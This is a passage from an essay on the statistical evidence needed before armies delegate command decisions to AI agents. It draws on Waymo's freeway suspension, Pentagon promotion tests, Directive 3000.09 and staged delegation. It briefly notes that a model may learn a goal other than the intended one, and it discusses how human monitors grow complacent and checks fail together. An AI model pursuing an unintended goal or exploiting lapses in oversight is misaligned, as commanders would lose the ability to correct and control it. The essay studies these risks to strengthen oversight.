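The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n trials without a failure less than one time in twenty.

| Clean trials | Failure rate below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
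| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if the brigade agent had won all 100 of its battles, the army could only have concluded that the agent loses fewer than 3 in 100 in the simulator. Showing that the aircraft program fails less than once in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 clean trials. One failure would raise this to about 47,000.

Someone willing to act on an average estimate of the failure rate could accept less evidence. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure on the next trial after n trials without a failure would be 1/(n + 2), which falls to 1 in 10,000 after about 10,000 trials. But that starting assumption is arbitrary, and someone with good reason to suspect a hidden flaw should not make it.

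Independent checks can reduce the number of trials needed. If two checks each miss 1 error in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same error only 1 time in 10,000. An army could then test each check with about 300 trials without a miss, instead of 30,000. This doesn't work if the checks miss the same errors, as two copies of one model would, or a model and an officer who trusts whatever it recommends. Showing directly that they don't miss the same errors would again take thousands of trials.

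### A domain where people can collect the evidence

Driverless taxis are an example of AI with a large body of target evidence. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, has published comparisons covering more than 100 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

This is much better evidence than any simulator could provide, because the cars drove in real traffic and there are plenty of human crash records to compare them with. Injury crashes are also common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. Even 100 million miles without a death would only show that the death rate is below about 3 per 100 million miles, and the rate on American roads is already less than half that.

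The same company then had trouble in a situation that its average barely reflects. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo then paused its freeway rides everywhere.

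The favourable comparison and the ban can both be justified, because a huge number of miles can include few trials of the situation that matters. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. Most freeway miles also contain no construction. Suppose a car meets an active freeway closure once in a million miles. In 100 million miles, Waymo's cars would meet 100 closures, and even if they handled every one correctly, the failure rate could still be about 3 percent.

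The three cars also ran the same kind of software and met the same closure, so they don't count as three independent trials. Human drivers might have chosen differently from one another.

Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports the regulator's view that the problem persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Within six months, and with no reported injuries, people discovered the flaw in use, tried to fix it, found that the fix had not worked and withdrew permission.

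### Why war supplies so few trials

An army that ordered a brigade attack every day would need 82 years to collect 30,000 trials. By then it would have replaced the agent many times, and each new version could have a different failure rate. Waymo updates its software too, so its mileage also spans a series of versions, but unlike the army, it collects new miles quickly enough to check whether the latest version is still safe.

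The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Other drivers rarely try to make a taxi crash, whereas an enemy looks for the agent's weaknesses and recreates the conditions that expose them. One way to allow for this is to count opponents instead of battles. KataGo's years of ordinary games, for example, included no trials against an opponent trained to beat it.

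An army could apply the rule to attacks by its own testers. If 20 independent teams each spent a month trying to defeat the brigade agent and none succeeded, the army could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 14 percent of similar teams would succeed. (The 3/n approximation gives 15 percent, which is slightly too high for so few trials.) That evidence would be useful, but it would take 20 team-months of expert work and still leave much more doubt than 3,000 ordinary battles appear to leave. A real enemy might also have more time, more money and a stolen copy of the agent.

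### How armies choose generals

No general has passed 30,000 clean trials either. An advocate might say that if armies can promote people on narrow evidence, it is unfair to demand so much more of AI.

The US armed forces have long chosen generals and admirals by reviewing their performance reports, command assignments, education and operational experience, according to *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026). In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an additional test, the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, in which candidates must solve a military problem under pressure. On 1 October, the Marine Corps announced that it had begun planning its own version (Terrill, 2026, *Marine Corps plans new warfighter test for future generals*). *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026) summarises a news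 report that lists digital wargames and simulations among the formats.

The Pentagon will therefore infer something about how a colonel would command in war from performance in a simulation, as the army in the brigade example does with its agent. It will take years to check that inference by comparing scores with later performance, and officers who are not promoted will never show how they would have done as generals.

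But the colonel's test score is only a small part of the evidence. The Marine Corps' training chief said the test "complements what we already know" about an officer. Task & Purpose reports that candidates must have spent at least 22 months in assignments involving more than one service. By then, several superiors have watched the colonel handle budgets, accidents, frightened soldiers and bad orders.

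General knowledge about people fills many of the remaining gaps in the colonel's record. An adult who can plan an attack on a map almost certainly understands that trucks need roads, that prisoners are human beings and that an order to hold a bridge no longer applies once the war ends, so nobody has to test for this. In Norton's terms, facts about what people have in common license the step from the colonel's record to new situations, much as facts about elements license the step from one sample of bismuth to the next. People also fail in familiar ways, such as panicking or tiring, and armies have staffs, inspections and rules for relieving commanders partly for this reason.

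In the first weeks of the First World War, the French commander Joseph Joffre dismissed dozens of generals whom the army had promoted in peacetime. An army will sometimes promote bad generals, but it can remove them, and a replacement will probably not have exactly the same fault. If 30 brigades use copies of one agent, any fault in the agent affects all 30, and replacing one copy with another does not fix it.

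We don't yet have background knowledge about AI as good as what we have about people. A model can have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. It may also have learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. A record of how earlier systems performed in tests and later in use would help, but each new training method makes that record less relevant.

An army can give the same AI agent the same decision a thousand times, then change one fact and run it again, which it can't do with a human officer. For some tasks, such as sorting reports, this could produce much better evidence than exists for any officer. Tests of attack planning, however, would still only provide evidence about how the agent plans simulated attacks, not real ones.

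The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who rejects AI for not meeting a standard that no human meets, but it doesn't make the 95 wins sufficient evidence. People know more about colonels than about AI agents, so an AI agent needs more testing on the task itself than a colonel does.

### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rules on testing autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its 2023 text requires:

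- realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures";
- a design that keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator;
- approval by three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military starts using the weapon;
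- a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially;
- monitoring in use, so that people notice when changed conditions call for more testing.

Some weapons need no senior review, including human-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

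Several of these requirements address the weaknesses of the inference from games. A record against the simulator's usual opponents would not satisfy the first, and an old record would not automatically cover a new mission. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate, so "sufficient confidence" could mean 60 trials without a failure or 30,000. Scharre notes in a CNAS commentary (2023) that the previous version required testing to "ensure" these results, and he calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will never fail. Officials could make it more demanding by stating the consequences of success and failure for each weapon and deriving the maximum failure rate from them.

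The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the earlier policy. Both versions instead call for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive covers only weapons, which leaves a larger gap for AI in command. Its rules would apply to the weapon system if the brigade agent sent orders directly to armed drones that then chose their own targets, but the rules probably would not apply if the agent wrote a plan that soldiers carried out. Yet a bad plan could kill more people than a faulty drone.

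The test procedures also have a gap. The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, requires test data that the developers have never seen, including examples unlike those used in training. This is a sensible guard against systems that do well only in familiar conditions. But as issued, the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. These methods underlie the game-playing programs and the language models that people now propose for command.

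Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Delegating in stages

An army that cannot get enough evidence beforehand could delegate a little at a time and collect evidence as it goes. For the brigade agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the army can learn | What stays unknown |
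|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Makes forecasts and plans that nobody uses | Whether its forecasts come true | Whether its plans would have worked |
| Advice | Proposes plans that officers can reject | Whether staffs do better with it | How it does when nobody rejects its bad plans |
| Limited authority | Sends supplies by routes it chooses | How it does when errors are cheap | How well it plans attacks |
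| Wider authority | Orders small attacks within fixed limits | How it does against a real enemy | Its rate of rare disasters |

The best argument for this approach is that it replaces simulated evidence with real evidence while L is still small. A convoy that takes a bad road arrives late, and the army can take the job back the next day. The regulator could likewise withdraw Waymo's freeway service without stopping its taxis on city streets, and the company continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

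However, moving from each stage to the next still means inferring competence at one task from success at another. Planning ten thousand good supply routes is weak evidence that the agent can plan an attack, for the same reason that winning at Go is. An enemy who notices the stages might also leave the supply convoys alone and exploit the agent's weaknesses only once the agent controls something valuable, in which case the agent's record would look strongest just before its worst failures.

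People may also lose the ability to take the decision back. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People stop paying close attention to a system that keeps succeeding, and their unused skills decay. After five years of good advice, an army might still have the authority to switch off its planning agent but no staff who could plan well without it.

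An army can reduce this risk by having some staffs keep planning without AI, inserting known errors into the agent's advice during exercises to check whether officers notice, and deciding in advance what results would end the delegation. Someone other than the agent's users should apply that last rule, because a commander who relies on the agent's speed has a strong reason to keep it running. California could suspend Waymo's freeway service because the regulator did not depend on the company's income.

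Pfaff also doubts that reliability is the right standard for plans, since a plan can fail and still have been the best one available. He would judge the whole team of people and machines by how well it understands and adapts to its surroundings, and would have commanders decide which functions to delegate and which judgments to keep. This approach suits the advice stage, where officers can still revise a plan. It provides less guidance on when to let a machine act alone, because commanders would still need a threshold for how well the team must understand and adapt.

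Withdrawing an agent's authority does not undo the decisions it has already made. If a program shoots down an airliner, the army can switch it off but cannot bring back the passengers. Staged delegation works best when errors do little harm and are noticed quickly, as with supply routes. Nuclear retargeting has no such first stage in real use, because even a small nuclear war would be catastrophic.
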